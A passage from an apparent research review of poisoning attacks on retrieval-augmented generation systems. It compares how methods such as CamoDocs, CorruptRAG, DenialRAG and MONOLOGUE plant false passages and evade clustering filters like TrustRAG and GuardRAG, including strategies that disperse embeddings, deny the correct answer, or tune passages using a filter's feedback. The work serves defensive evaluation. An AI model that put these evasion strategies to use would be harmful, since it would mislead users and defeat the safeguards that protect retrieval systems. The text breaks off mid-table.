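The passages' similarity to one another may explain this. Under the encoder that TrustRAG uses for clustering, their mean cosine similarity was about 0.84 with CamoDocs' replacements and 0.90 with random ones. Jung and colleagues set TrustRAG's similarity threshold between the two, at 0.88. The attack therefore only needed to disperse the passages enough to bring their average similarity below the threshold, and the CamoDocs passages are still quite similar.

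Jung and colleagues also prove a limit on dispersal. If $p_1,\dots,p_B$ are the passages' embeddings, *c* is their mean and *q* is the question's embedding, then

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\|p_j-q\|^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\|p_j-c\|^2 + \|c-q\|^2.$$

The left side measures how far the passages are from the question, and the first term on the right measures how far they are from their own centre. The last term can't be negative, so the passages' spread around their centre can't exceed their distance from the question. This limit applies to vectors of any length, but for unit-length vectors it is looser than the bound derived earlier. For the earlier example of five passages with *s* = 0.7, the lowest possible mean cosine is 0.25 under this limit and 0.36 under the earlier bound.

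In the same test against TrustRAG, repeating the question in each CamoDocs passage lowered the attack success rate from 29.1% to 10.4%, which shows the conflict in practice.

### CamoDocs against seven defences

The main tests used 1,000 questions from each dataset, with ten poisoned passages per question and a retrieval depth of five. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each attack succeeded. The table shows the HotpotQA results for two commercial models. Each cell gives the ASR for PoisonedRAG, then for CamoDocs.

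| Defence | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude-Haiku-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Query detection: removes passages that repeat the question | 9.2%, 75.5% | 1.9%, 72.2% |
| Divide-and-Vote: answers from each passage separately, then votes | 60.4%, 69.4% | 56.5%, 63.7% |
| RobustRAG: combines keywords from separate answers | 52.4%, 61.3% | 47.3%, 56.2% |
| Isolation Forest: removes outliers | 62.2%, 75.7% | 61.2%, 72.2% |
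| Language-model filter: judges each passage | 62.8%, 70.0% | 65.0%, 67.7% |
| Reranking: reorders passages by relevance | 61.3%, 56.8% | 62.5%, 45.3% |
| TrustRAG | 5.6%, 23.9% | 3.7%, 8.3% |

TrustRAG was the most effective defence against CamoDocs with both models. With GPT-5.4-mini, CamoDocs still succeeded about four times as often as PoisonedRAG, and the single-passage attack CorruptRAG had a 19.4% success rate.

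The Isolation Forest result is weaker evidence about camouflage. This method divides the embeddings at random and flags those that take few divisions to separate from the rest. In these tests, it always discarded two of the five retrieved passages. About 94% of the passages retrieved on HotpotQA were poisoned, so the three that remained were usually poisoned. When most passages are poisoned, a benign passage is also more likely to look like the outlier. PoisonedRAG, whose passages form tight groups, got past the same test on more than 60% of questions.

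CamoDocs did much worse on the other two datasets. The next table averages the results for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, again with PoisonedRAG first.

| Dataset | Isolation Forest | TrustRAG | Average over all seven defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.3%, 76.1% | 8.2%, 26.5% | 45.0%, 62.1% |
| NQ | 67.2%, 42.4% | 6.8%, 10.4% | 44.1%, 33.2% |
| MS MARCO | 60.8%, 24.2% | 13.2%, 18.5% | 44.6%, 25.2% |

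On NQ and MS MARCO, CamoDocs was less effective than PoisonedRAG on average, and its advantage against TrustRAG was only four to five percentage points. Retrieval is probably the main reason, since average ASR on NQ under Isolation Forest rose from 42.4% to 72.9% when Jung and colleagues added the question to each passage.

Planting more passages didn't help against TrustRAG either. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, raising the poison budget from 10 to 25 lowered ASR from 29.1% to 19.0%. The poisoned share of the passages left after filtering fell from 70% to 48%. Jung and colleagues suggest that the extra passages form a denser cluster. However, they created these passages by cutting the drafts into smaller pieces, which may also have changed how well each passage worked.

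They also replaced K-means in TrustRAG with DBSCAN and measured an ASR of 37% to 39%. At every radius they tried, DBSCAN labelled about 95% or more of the passages as noise and removed nothing. They conclude that dispersal makes density-based detection harder, but the radii may have been too small. For unit-length vectors, a mean cosine of 0.84 corresponds to a distance of about 0.56, so the largest radius, 1.0, should have joined most of the passages. The test may have used unnormalized embeddings, which would make the distances much larger.

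The test still shows how TrustRAG performs without an effective clustering step. ASR was about 38% in that case, compared with 29% with K-means and about 76% under defences that had almost no effect, such as Isolation Forest. TrustRAG's later check therefore seems to stop about half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, while clustering lowers ASR by only about nine more percentage points.

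The replacement words could also expose the attack, because some of them have nothing to do with the passage's subject. A perplexity filter, which removes unnatural text, left ASR at 75.9%, but its threshold was very permissive. Jung and colleagues set it at the highest perplexity found in any benign passage, roughly 20,000, while the CamoDocs passages averaged about 400. They didn't test a stricter threshold.

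### Poison at the centre of benign clusters

CamoDocs moves poisoned passages away from one another. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead move each poisoned item towards a different group of benign ones. They attack a system that receives a medical image, finds similar images in a collection, and passes those images and their written reports to a model.

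The attacker doesn't know which images users will submit but has a sample of images like those in the collection. The attacker divides this sample into clusters and finds an image near the centre of each. They change its pixels slightly to move its embedding closer to the centre, then pair the image with a subtly falsified report. In the main tests, the attacker planted 40 of these pairs, one per cluster, making up less than 1% of the collection.

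Central placement defeats outlier tests for a geometric reason. Take *n* benign embeddings $h_1,\dots,h_n$ with mean $\mu$, and let *V* be their mean squared distance from $\mu$. By the same identity as before, the mean squared distance from any point *x* to the benign embeddings is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|h_i-x\|^2 = V + \|x-\mu\|^2.$$

This is smallest when *x* is at the centre, where it equals *V*. It averages 2*V* for the benign items. By this measure, a poisoned item at the centre looks more typical than the average benign item, so a test that removes distant items would not flag it.

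Yang and colleagues tested several defences on IU-XRay, a collection of chest X-rays. The table gives the share of test images for which at least one poisoned item was retrieved. It does not show how often the answers were wrong.

| Defence | One item retrieved | Five items retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 75.9% |
| Removing unusually dense or sparse image clusters | 30.9% | 72.9% |
| Removing unusually dense or sparse text clusters | 33.3% | 75.9% |
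| Removing outliers among the retrieved items | 29.6% | 74.1% |
| Removing items whose image and report don't match | 29.9% | 57.9% |

Neither clustering nor outlier removal made much difference. Comparing each image with its report worked better when the system retrieved five items, but the system still retrieved poison for more than half of the test images. The effect on the final output was smaller, with performance across all tasks and models falling by an average of 8.78% when the system retrieved one item.

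These tests included none of the published text filters. SeCon-RAG's cluster rule looks for documents unusually close to their cluster's centre, so it might flag poison placed this way. It would also flag genuine items near the centre, and SeCon-RAG would need its second check to keep them.

The results apply only partly to text. In this system, the image alone determines what the retriever returns, so the attacker can falsify the report without changing its chance of retrieval. In a text-only system, the same words determine both retrieval and the answer. An attacker can also change pixels too slightly to see, but has to change words to move a text embedding, as the out-of-place words in CamoDocs show. Medical images are also unusually similar to each other, so a cluster centre matches many possible queries well.

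The failure of text clustering is more relevant, because it suggests that lightly edited versions of genuine documents can blend in. But each report accompanied a different image, and the attack didn't aim at one target answer, so the reports had no common claim that would make them cluster. If an attacker instead wrote several passages for the same question and placed them all near one centre, they would also be near one another and would form the tight group that a clustering filter is designed to detect.

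### What each method costs the attacker

Splitting a claim across passages makes the attack depend on retrieving them together. If two passages are both necessary and each reaches the model on 80% of questions, independently of the other, both reach it on only 64%. A filter can also stop the attack by removing either one. Micro-Collaborative Poisoning is less fragile because its passages all support the same answer and the attack can work without some of them. But most of these passages are weak evidence on their own, and a system that retrieves only two passages gives the model little of that evidence to combine.

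CamoDocs does not depend on a particular combination of passages, but half of each passage does nothing to support the false answer. Leaving out the question also makes retrieval less reliable. Preparing ten passages for one question took about 32 minutes on one graphics processor. The attack may also depend on how the system stores documents. Many systems split documents into shorter passages before indexing them, and a split between the two halves would separate the false text from the words that disperse it. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that different preprocessing could change their results.

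Central placement requires the most knowledge of the collection, since the attacker needs a representative sample, which Yang and colleagues argue can be obtained by querying the system. It requires the least knowledge of users because the attacker doesn't need to know any question in advance. The attack makes the system's output less accurate, but it doesn't make the system give a chosen false answer to a chosen question.

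## Planting a single strong passage among benign ones

CamoDocs and Divide and Doubt spread their poisoned passages apart, but a filter can still compare the several passages that support the same answer. An attacker who plants only one passage for a question leaves the filter no pair of poisoned passages to compare. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the embeddings retrieved for a sample NQ question, larger numbers of poisoned passages formed their own group, but a single one lay among the benign passages.

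After a false passage gets through the filter, it must still influence the answering model, which receives it alongside several benign ones. PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 48% of NQ questions under these conditions. Newer attacks succeed more often because the false passage includes a reason to disregard the other evidence.

### The smallest group a filter can remove

TrustRAG's ROUGE-L test deliberately keeps a group that mixes a lone poisoned passage with benign ones, and leaves the conflict to the second stage. Zhou and colleagues' scores allow a rough estimate of how often the poison gets through. Suppose each question retrieves one poisoned and four benign passages, and the first stage removes a share *r* of the poisoned passages and a share *ℓ* of the benign ones. Pooled over all questions, the F1 score is then

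$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + 4\ell}.$$

On NQ, the first stage had an F1 of 3.1% and removed 13.8% of the benign passages, so *r* is about 2%. Without the ROUGE-L test, F1 was 35.8% and the filter removed 45% of the benign passages, which puts *r* at about 61%. Removing the test would therefore catch more of the poison but also discard more of the good evidence.

Zhou and colleagues measured a drop of 23 percentage points in ASR for the first stage on NQ with Llama-3.1-8B. Removing 2% of the poison can't explain a drop that large. Perhaps the model received different instructions in the two set-ups. With GPT-4o, the same stage made little difference on NQ and left ASR on MS MARCO unchanged at 24%.

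The best number of passages for an attacker to plant depends on the filter. GuardRAG's minimum cluster size is three, so two poisoned passages also escape unless a benign passage is close enough to join them. Adding the second passage raised PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ to 76%. Against TrustRAG, which has no such minimum, planting two passages instead of one makes the attack much easier to stop.

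Lowering GuardRAG's minimum to two would create a different problem, because a compact pair can have a higher suspicion score than a larger cluster. The score divides by the average distance of a cluster's members from their centre. For *n* passages that are all a distance *d* apart, that average is

$$\sigma = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{2n}}.$$

If two clusters are equally relevant to the question, a pair scores about 2.20/*d* and a group of five about 2.83/*d*. A benign pair would therefore outscore five poisoned passages if it were at least 22% closer together. For black-box PoisonedRAG on NQ, whose passages have a mean distance of 0.376, an equally relevant benign pair less than about 0.29 apart would outscore the poison. Two articles that state the same fact in nearly the same words could be that close, and GuardRAG would remove them instead of the poison.

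### When the correct passages form the tight group

If only one passage is poisoned, any tight group consists mostly or entirely of benign passages, so a filter that removes the group can help the attacker.

RAGDefender's rules imply that, in the most extreme case, a single poisoned passage could be the only one the model reads. Suppose the retriever returns one poisoned and four benign passages for a question that a single passage can answer, and the clustering step correctly puts the poisoned passage in a cluster by itself. If most of the five passages share the important keywords, RAGDefender treats the larger cluster as the poisoned one and estimates that there are four poisoned passages. It then selects the six most similar pairs. If these are the six pairs of benign passages, the filter removes all four benign passages.

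If fewer passages share the keywords, RAGDefender correctly estimates that one passage is poisoned. But it removes one passage from the most similar pair in the set, and both of those are probably benign. Both outcomes follow from the published rules and are not measured results.

GuardRAG has a similar weakness. In its test with paraphrases of correct passages, described earlier, clustering removed more than three of the ten passages per question. A single poisoned passage outside the cluster would have remained, with fewer other passages alongside it.

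How often this happens depends on how many correct passages the retriever finds. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that, for most of 50 NQ questions tested without poison, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Only a few questions had four. Groups of three or more agreeing passages should therefore be uncommon on NQ at a retrieval depth of five. They are more likely at GuardRAG's depth of ten, or in a collection that covers the same fact in several documents.

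TrustRAG's first stage removes benign passages while leaving the poison. With one poisoned passage planted, it discarded 14% of the benign passages on NQ, 20% on HotpotQA and 28% on MS MARCO. On MS MARCO, the model would then receive the poison alongside about three benign passages instead of four. But the effect on answers was small. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, ASR on MS MARCO was 43% without a defence and 44% with the first stage.

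### Calling the correct answer outdated

A single PoisonedRAG passage states the false answer and doesn't mention the correct one, so the model has to choose between conflicting sources. CorruptRAG, the attack introduced in *Practical Poisoning Attacks*, presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by newer information. The benign passages then fit the attacker's account, because older sources would likely repeat the outdated answer. One version of the attack uses the same wording for every question. In the other, CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites the claim as ordinary text.

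The tests used 100 questions each from NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with five passages retrieved and one planted. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo generated the answers. The two versions of the attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 84% to 98%, compared with 52% to 83% for a single black-box PoisonedRAG passage. Retrieving up to 30 passages made little difference.

None of the four defences in that study was a clustering filter. One defence adds more correct passages to the evidence, which normally works well against poisoning. On NQ with GPT-4o-mini, it lowered PoisonedRAG's ASR from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 95–97% to 80–81%. Adding benign passages that agree with each other does little to refute a claim that they are all out of date. A language model used as a detector caught 95% of prompt injections but only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages. Rewording the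 question and warning the model about injected instructions also had little effect on NQ.

### Adding signs of authority

AuthChain, which Chang, Li and colleagues introduced in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), supports the false answer with a self-contained chain of evidence that cites invented experts or institutions. This makes the false answer look better sourced than the answer in the benign passages. AuthChain generally avoids mentioning the correct answer.

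Other researchers have since used AuthChain as a baseline on NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, measured an ASR of 29% to 87% across eight answering models. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, measured 28% to 75% across four models. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. Only Zhurekbay and colleagues ran AuthChain against a clustering filter, TrustRAG.

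### Naming the correct answer and denying it

DenialRAG, an attack described in an August 2026 preprint, uses a passage that names the correct answer, says it is wrong, and explains how earlier sources came to report it. An attacker might otherwise avoid naming the correct answer for fear of reminding the model of what it already knows. In one test question, about the number of episodes in the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire*, the correct answer is 23 and the target answer is 24. The passage attributes the lower number to summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

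Zhurekbay and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the same three datasets. Without poison, the system answered all of these questions correctly. The attack success rate ranged from 31% with GPT-5.5 on MS MARCO to 94% with Mistral-7B on HotpotQA.

An ablation with four of the models tested whether the denial mattered. With the full passage, ASR averaged between 70% and 79%, depending on the dataset. Removing the denial lowered ASR by 20.5 percentage points on NQ, 12.6 on HotpotQA and 18.2 on MS MARCO. A one-sentence denial recovered much of the difference. A correction that didn't name the correct answer worked less well, perhaps because it gave the model no reason to reject the particular answer it remembered.

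Adding benign passages did little to weaken the attack. On NQ, Zhurekbay and colleagues kept the poisoned passage in the model's input and varied the number of benign passages around it. With Mistral-7B, the attack success rate was 87% when the model read only the poisoned passage and 93% when it also read 19 benign ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell only from 86% to 83%. When the input held five passages, the position of the poisoned one made almost no difference.

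The study tested TrustRAG and four defences that don't use clustering. Rewording the question was the least effective. RobustRAG, which answers from separate groups of passages and combines the results, reduced DenialRAG's attack success rate to between 3% and 42%. AstuteRAG, which compares the passages with the model's own knowledge, reduced it to 8% with GPT-5.2 but left it at 75% to 86% with Mistral-7B.

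### Telling a story of how the fact changed

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer explanation. Its passage begins with the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and cites several authorities as now agreeing on the false answer. CorruptRAG's passages also state that the facts have changed, but don't give a cause. Asking for more invented authorities made little difference to ToxicRAG's success.

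In this September 2026 preprint, the attack success rate was 86–91% on NQ, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS MARCO. The answering models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and two Llama 3 models with eight billion parameters each. Lu and colleagues tested no defences, so their results give no direct evidence about clustering filters.

They also give little evidence that one passage can overcome a benign majority. The only benign passages in each collection were those that the benchmark links to the 100 test questions (between 115 and 127 for NQ). Each collection also contained 100 poisoned passages, one for each question, so nearly half of it was poisoned. On average, 47% of the passages retrieved for an NQ question were poisoned, although some of them targeted other questions. Relevant benign passages supporting the correct answer averaged only slightly more than one per question.

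The MS MARCO collection, with 9,139 benign passages, is a better test. There, the retriever returned a poisoned passage for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61–63% of all questions. The story therefore seems to have worked nearly every time it was retrieved.

ToxicRAG's reported advantage over other attacks is uncertain. Its ASR was up to 11 percentage points higher than the best alternative's, but the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions, and each result comes from one run. In a separate experiment with the same retriever, answering model and retrieval depth, ToxicRAG's ASR on NQ was 71% instead of 88%.

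### Conceding the correct answer

Zhao and colleagues argue that models tend to reject open contradictions but accept official corrections. MONOLOGUE, their October 2026 attack, therefore uses a passage that presents the correct answer as the established record and then reports a later revision. In the passage for the *Chicago Fire* question, studio records first listed 23 episodes and later confirmed 24.

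Before writing the passage, the attacker asks the target system six questions to learn which sources it treats as reliable and what gaps in its knowledge it reports. This requires more access than the other four attacks, but its benefit isn't clear. With Llama-3.1-8B, ASR went from 73% to 82% on NQ, from 77% to 82% on HotpotQA, and from 41% to 40% on MS MARCO when the attacker asked the questions. None of these differences was statistically significant.

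With Llama-3.1-8B, MONOLOGUE's attack success rate (ASR) was 82% on NQ, 82% on HotpotQA and 40% on MS MARCO. Zhao and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4-14B, where ASR ranged from 24% to 81%. They did not test a clustering filter as a defence. The most effective defences they tested with Llama-3.1-8B were AstuteRAG (also called ASTUTE), which left ASR at 21% to 46%, and a method similar to RobustRAG, which left it at 20% to 43%. InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the evidence supports its answer, left ASR at 50% to 75%. Rewriting the retrieved passages left it at 39% to 77%.

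An ablation on NQ compared three ways of treating the correct answer, with and without an explanation of why the record changed:

| Treatment of the correct answer | ASR with an explanation | ASR without one |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as the earlier record | 82% | 65% |
| Denied | 73% | 64% |
| Not mentioned | 60% | 55% |

Mentioning the correct answer helped the attack whether the passage accepted or denied that answer, which agrees with the DenialRAG ablation. The evidence that accepting it works better than denying it is weaker. The nine-point difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078), and without an explanation the two were almost equal.

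### How these arguments affect the scoring

Passages that mention both the correct and false answers make ASR harder to measure. In the *Chicago Fire* case, Llama-3.1-8B responded that the season was first listed with 23 episodes but later studio records confirmed 24. The response presents the false answer, 24, as confirmed, but strict ASR would count the attack as a failure because the response also contains the correct answer.

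As described earlier, Zhurekbay and colleagues' string matching has the opposite problem because it counts responses that mention the false answer only to reject it. Zhao and colleagues avoid both problems by having a language model judge which answer the response endorses. They manually checked 150 of its decisions and found that 98% were correct.

### Comparisons under the same conditions

Results from different studies are too inconsistent to rank these attacks. With GPT-4o on NQ, for example, *Practical Poisoning Attacks* reports an attack success rate of 85% for CorruptRAG-AK, while Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 44%, although both studies used Contriever and a retrieval depth of five.

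Zhurekbay and colleagues ran four of the attacks with one planted passage each, including a single-passage version of PoisonedRAG. The table gives ASR averaged over the three datasets and the six models they tested with defences.

| Attack | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52.6% | 49.7% |
| AuthChain | 67.2% | 44.1% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 73.7% | 60.9% |
| DenialRAG | 75.9% | 44.1% |

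DenialRAG was slightly more effective than CorruptRAG-AK without a defence but much less effective against TrustRAG. The study doesn't separate TrustRAG's two stages, so it isn't clear which one made the attacks less effective. The first stage, clustering, probably isn't the cause, since Zhou and colleagues found that it keeps nearly all lone poisoned passages.

These TrustRAG results are also much worse than those reported by its designers, Zhou and colleagues. For a single PoisonedRAG passage on NQ with Llama-3.1-8B, Zhurekbay and colleagues measured an ASR of 47%, while Zhou and colleagues measured 9% with both stages and 50% with only the first. The second stage may therefore have had little effect in the newer test, although the two studies also selected their questions differently. Repeating the question in the poisoned passage doesn't explain the gap, because it made little difference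 when Zhou and colleagues tested it with Mistral-Nemo-12B. They measured 14% with the question and 11% without it.

In the CamoDocs tests described earlier, CorruptRAG's ASR against TrustRAG was 19.4% on HotpotQA with GPT-5.4-mini. CorruptRAG plants only one passage, but its ASR was within five percentage points of that of CamoDocs, which disperses a larger set. Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested attacks against TrustRAG on HotpotQA, and CorruptRAG-AK's lowest ASR with an OpenAI model was 62%. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from scoring, since Jung and colleagues used a judging model instead of string matching.

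Zhao and colleagues compared MONOLOGUE with three of the other attacks, again with one passage each and no defence. The next table shows their results, averaged over the four open-weight models.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | CorruptRAG-AK | MONOLOGUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 33.0% | 58.0% | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| HotpotQA | 35.0% | 68.5% | 52.5% | 75.5% |
| MS MARCO | 12.3% | 31.3% | 52.8% | 39.3% |

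MONOLOGUE had the highest average on NQ and HotpotQA, and CorruptRAG-AK had the highest on MS MARCO. Zhao and colleagues suspect that CorruptRAG's more direct wording suits MS MARCO's short, keyword-heavy questions. Even on NQ and HotpotQA, AuthChain did better than MONOLOGUE with Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4-14B. No study has compared all five attacks under the same conditions.

### Why success varies by model

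The answering model affects how often an attack succeeds and which attack works best. The table shows Zhurekbay and colleagues' results without a defence, averaged over the three datasets.

| Answering model | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | CorruptRAG-AK | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 79% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
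| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% |

DenialRAG's average ASR fell from about 84% with the first four models to about 53% with the last four, which Zhurekbay and colleagues call the frontier group. CorruptRAG-AK's fell only from about 77% to 65%. They suggest that a model can check a denial against what it learned in training, and that stronger models do this more reliably. This knowledge helps less against a claim that the facts have since changed, because the passage may be newer than the training data.

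This explanation fits GPT-5.5 well, since CorruptRAG-AK succeeded about twice as often as DenialRAG with that model, and it also fits GPT-5.2. But DenialRAG did slightly better with GPT-4o, and the two attacks were about equal with DeepSeek-V4-flash. The evidence therefore comes mainly from two models by the same developer, and no experiment varied whether the model could already answer correctly. ToxicRAG and MONOLOGUE also use the claim that the facts have changed, but they weren't tested on GPT models, so it isn't known whether they would work as well as CorruptRAG on GPT-5.5.

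A larger or newer model isn't always harder to mislead. DenialRAG succeeded more often with GPT-5.2 than with the older GPT-4o. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, CorruptRAG-AK did at least as well with Llama-3-70B as with Llama-3.1-8B on all three datasets. Differences in how models phrase their answers may also explain some of the variation in Zhurekbay and colleagues' results, because a model that discusses a false claim before rejecting it has a higher ASR under string matching than one that gives only the correct answer.

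## Tests in which the attacker knows the filter

A single strong passage can get past a clustering filter even if the attacker doesn't know about the filter. An attacker who plants several passages has to evade it, and success depends on what the attacker knows about it. In the published tests, the attacker knows nothing about the defence, knows the principle behind it, or can submit trial passages and see which ones it removes.

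Most of the low attack success rates (ASRs) reported for clustering filters come from tests with PoisonedRAG, whose attacker knows nothing about the filters. Divide and Doubt (DND) and CamoDocs assume an attacker who knows that some defences compare passages with one another. The DND attacker gets no feedback from the filter, so the ASRs of 14% to 47% against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG are not an upper limit. An attacker with access to the filter could start from the same passages and rewrite any that the filter removed.

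Several developers have run adaptive tests on their own defences. In one such test, described earlier, Zhou and colleagues used varied passages, and TrustRAG kept ASR at 9% or lower. Such results depend heavily on what the developers assume about the attacker.

### Dividing the poison into two groups

Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG against one attacker who knew its principle and one who received feedback from it. Both planted five passages per question, and GuardRAG retrieved ten. The default set-up used 100 HotpotQA questions and Llama-2-13B as the answering model.

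| Attack | Questions with at least three poisoned passages retrieved | Poison filtering rate | ASR without GuardRAG | ASR with GuardRAG | Accuracy with GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, of three and two passages | 100% | 99% | 76% | 6% | 88% |
| Five passages selected with feedback | 93% | 72% | 77% | 23% | 64% |

The attacker who knew the filter's principle wrote five passages in two groups with different content, so that they would be less likely to form one cluster. This attack did no better than ordinary black-box PoisonedRAG. With the same answering model and dataset, both had an attack success rate (ASR) of 6% and left accuracy at 88%.

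The filtering rate suggests that the two groups hardly ever stayed apart. GuardRAG removes at most one cluster, so with separate groups it could have removed only three of the five poisoned passages, or 60%. Even if it had also dropped one of the other two as a near-duplicate, the rate would have been 80%. The measured rate was 99%, so the groups must nearly always have merged. If they stayed apart on a share *x* of the questions, and all five passages were retrieved each time, clustering could remove at most a share

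$$1 - 0.4x$$

of the poison. A rate of 99% then limits *x* to 2.5%. This is an inference from the filter's rules, not something that Jiao and colleagues measured.

GuardRAG's threshold probably explains the merging. Each poisoned passage had a close neighbour within its own group, so the largest gap in the nearest-neighbour distances still lay between the poisoned and the benign passages. GuardRAG sets the threshold in the middle of that gap, well above the distances inside either poisoned group. In the Schmeichel example, every poisoned passage had a neighbour within 0.37 and the threshold was 0.486, so two groups with an average distance of 0.48 between them would still have merged.

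The test therefore doesn't show how GuardRAG handles poison that actually forms two groups. Under its rules, GuardRAG would remove the group of three and pass the other two passages to the model.

### Selecting passages with the filter's feedback

The attacker with feedback wrote 15 candidate passages and used GuardRAG's responses to choose five that were less concentrated but still ranked well. To search the 3,003 possible sets of five, the attacker used beam search, which builds sets one passage at a time and continues only with the most promising partial sets.

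The chosen passages were as persuasive as the others, with an ASR of 77% when GuardRAG was off. They were retrieved slightly less often. With GuardRAG on, ASR was 23%, almost four times as high as in the test with two groups. The filter still prevented about 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded without it.

Accuracy was 24 percentage points lower than in the test with two groups, while ASR was 17 points higher. At least 13% of the responses contained neither the target answer nor the correct one, compared with at least 6% in the other test. ASR does not count these responses, so ASR alone understates the damage to GuardRAG's accuracy.

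A filtering rate of 72% means that 1.4 of five poisoned passages survive on average. GuardRAG could have missed all five on 28% of the questions and removed all five on the rest, or it could have let one or two through on most questions. Since the attack succeeds 77% of the time without a defense, the first pattern would give an attack success rate of about 22%, close to the measured 23%. Jiao and colleagues don't report which pattern occurred.

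An attacker with feedback could probably do better than 23%. The attacker in this test could only choose among 15 finished passages and couldn't revise them. HotpotQA is also an easy dataset for GuardRAG, which removed 99% of white-box PoisonedRAG's passages there but only 87% on MS MARCO.

Few outsiders can see what a deployed filter decides. An attacker could run a copy of GuardRAG, which needs no training and uses a public encoder, but its decisions also depend on the benign passages retrieved for each question. The attacker could predict those passages fairly well if the collection were Wikipedia, but much less well if it were a company's internal documents.

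### RAGDefender's adaptive tests

Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender against an attacker who knew how it works but got no feedback from it. The tests used MS MARCO, with twice as many poisoned passages as benign ones. When the attacker lowered the poisoned passages' cosine similarity to one another, RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 97% to 15%. With the defence in place, ASR was 12% when the attacker replaced words with synonyms, 8% when it paraphrased with different sentence structures, and 13% when it mixed methods. ASR was 5% when the attacker tried another way to change how the passages related to one another in embedding space.

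When the attacker didn't try to evade the filter, ASR at the same ratio averaged 7% across six answering models, with a range of 4% to 10%. Lowering the similarity may have doubled the ASR, though from a low starting point. The comparison is rough because the answering model isn't named in the account of the adaptive tests.

The passages remained persuasive after the changes. The synonym, paraphrase and mixed versions succeeded 73% to 80% of the time against RobustRAG, a defence that doesn't use clustering, so a weak attack doesn't explain RAGDefender's good results.

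It is less clear that the attacker spread the passages out, because the account doesn't give their similarity after the changes. The original gap on MS MARCO was so wide that the attacker could have lowered the similarity considerably without getting near the benign level. The tests of varied wording also showed that synonyms and paraphrases move embeddings only a little.

In another test, the attacker planted several groups of passages for one NQ question, each supporting a different false answer. For a question about the capital of France, one group might name London, another New York and a third Seoul. Poisoned passages outnumbered benign ones ten to one. The attack success rate was 99% without a defence and 18% with RAGDefender.

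This outcome resembles the merging in GuardRAG's test. RAGDefender divides the retrieved passages into only two clusters, so it would often have greatly underestimated the amount of poison if the false answers had been split between them. The low ASR suggests that the poisoned groups, despite giving different answers, usually merged with each other before merging with the benign passages. Sharing a question, as well as a claim, seems to place passages close together.

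Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that poisoned passages always form dense clusters, and they leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

### A defence that failed after a change of format

The sharpest contrast between adaptive and ordinary tests comes from *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which describes a defence that doesn't cluster passages. The defence has three layers. The first screens each document as it enters the collection, the second reorders retrieved passages by how trustworthy they appear, and the third compares answers from three language models made by different companies.

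Against PoisonedRAG's original passages on NQ, the three layers reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 79% to 1%. The researchers then kept the false text but changed the documents' format, adding titles and removing the exact question from the start. The first layer let through all 500 reformatted documents tested, which came from three collections. On NQ, ASR was 62% with the full defence and 56% without any defence. On HotpotQA, it was 85% with the defence and 86% without.

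The first layer checks each document separately for lexical and statistical signs of poison. It doesn't measure how similar documents are to one another, so its failure isn't evidence that a clustering filter would fail in the same way. One attack repeats the question, but an attacker can easily drop that repetition. Making the passages less similar is harder, because they all have to support the same answer.

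Without a defence, the change of format lowered ASR on NQ from 79% to 56%, probably because passages that don't repeat the question are harder to retrieve. An adaptive attack can therefore do worse than an ordinary one against an undefended system and still be far more dangerous to a defended one. Evaluating a defence needs a separate undefended baseline for each attack.

The remaining layers couldn't make up for the first because they relied on the same retrieved passages. Mohanty and colleagues had expected these layers to work as long as less than half of the passages were poisoned, but the limit depended on the collection and was as low as 21% in one. The three models could also agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement reached 0.96 while the attack success rate was close to 99%.

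### Rewritten poison and RAGuard

RAGuard shows how much an adaptive test depends on who designs the attack. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGuard as a filter that examines each passage separately. It retrieves 15 passages instead of five, splits each one in two, and measures the perplexity of both parts, which is how hard the text is for a language model to predict. It removes a passage if the perplexities of its two parts differ unusually or if either is unusually high. It also removes passages unusually similar to the question.

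The researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase the poisoned passages in one test and people rewrite them by hand in the other, to disguise them. The table gives the share of poisoned passages that RAGuard missed.

| Poisoned passages | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
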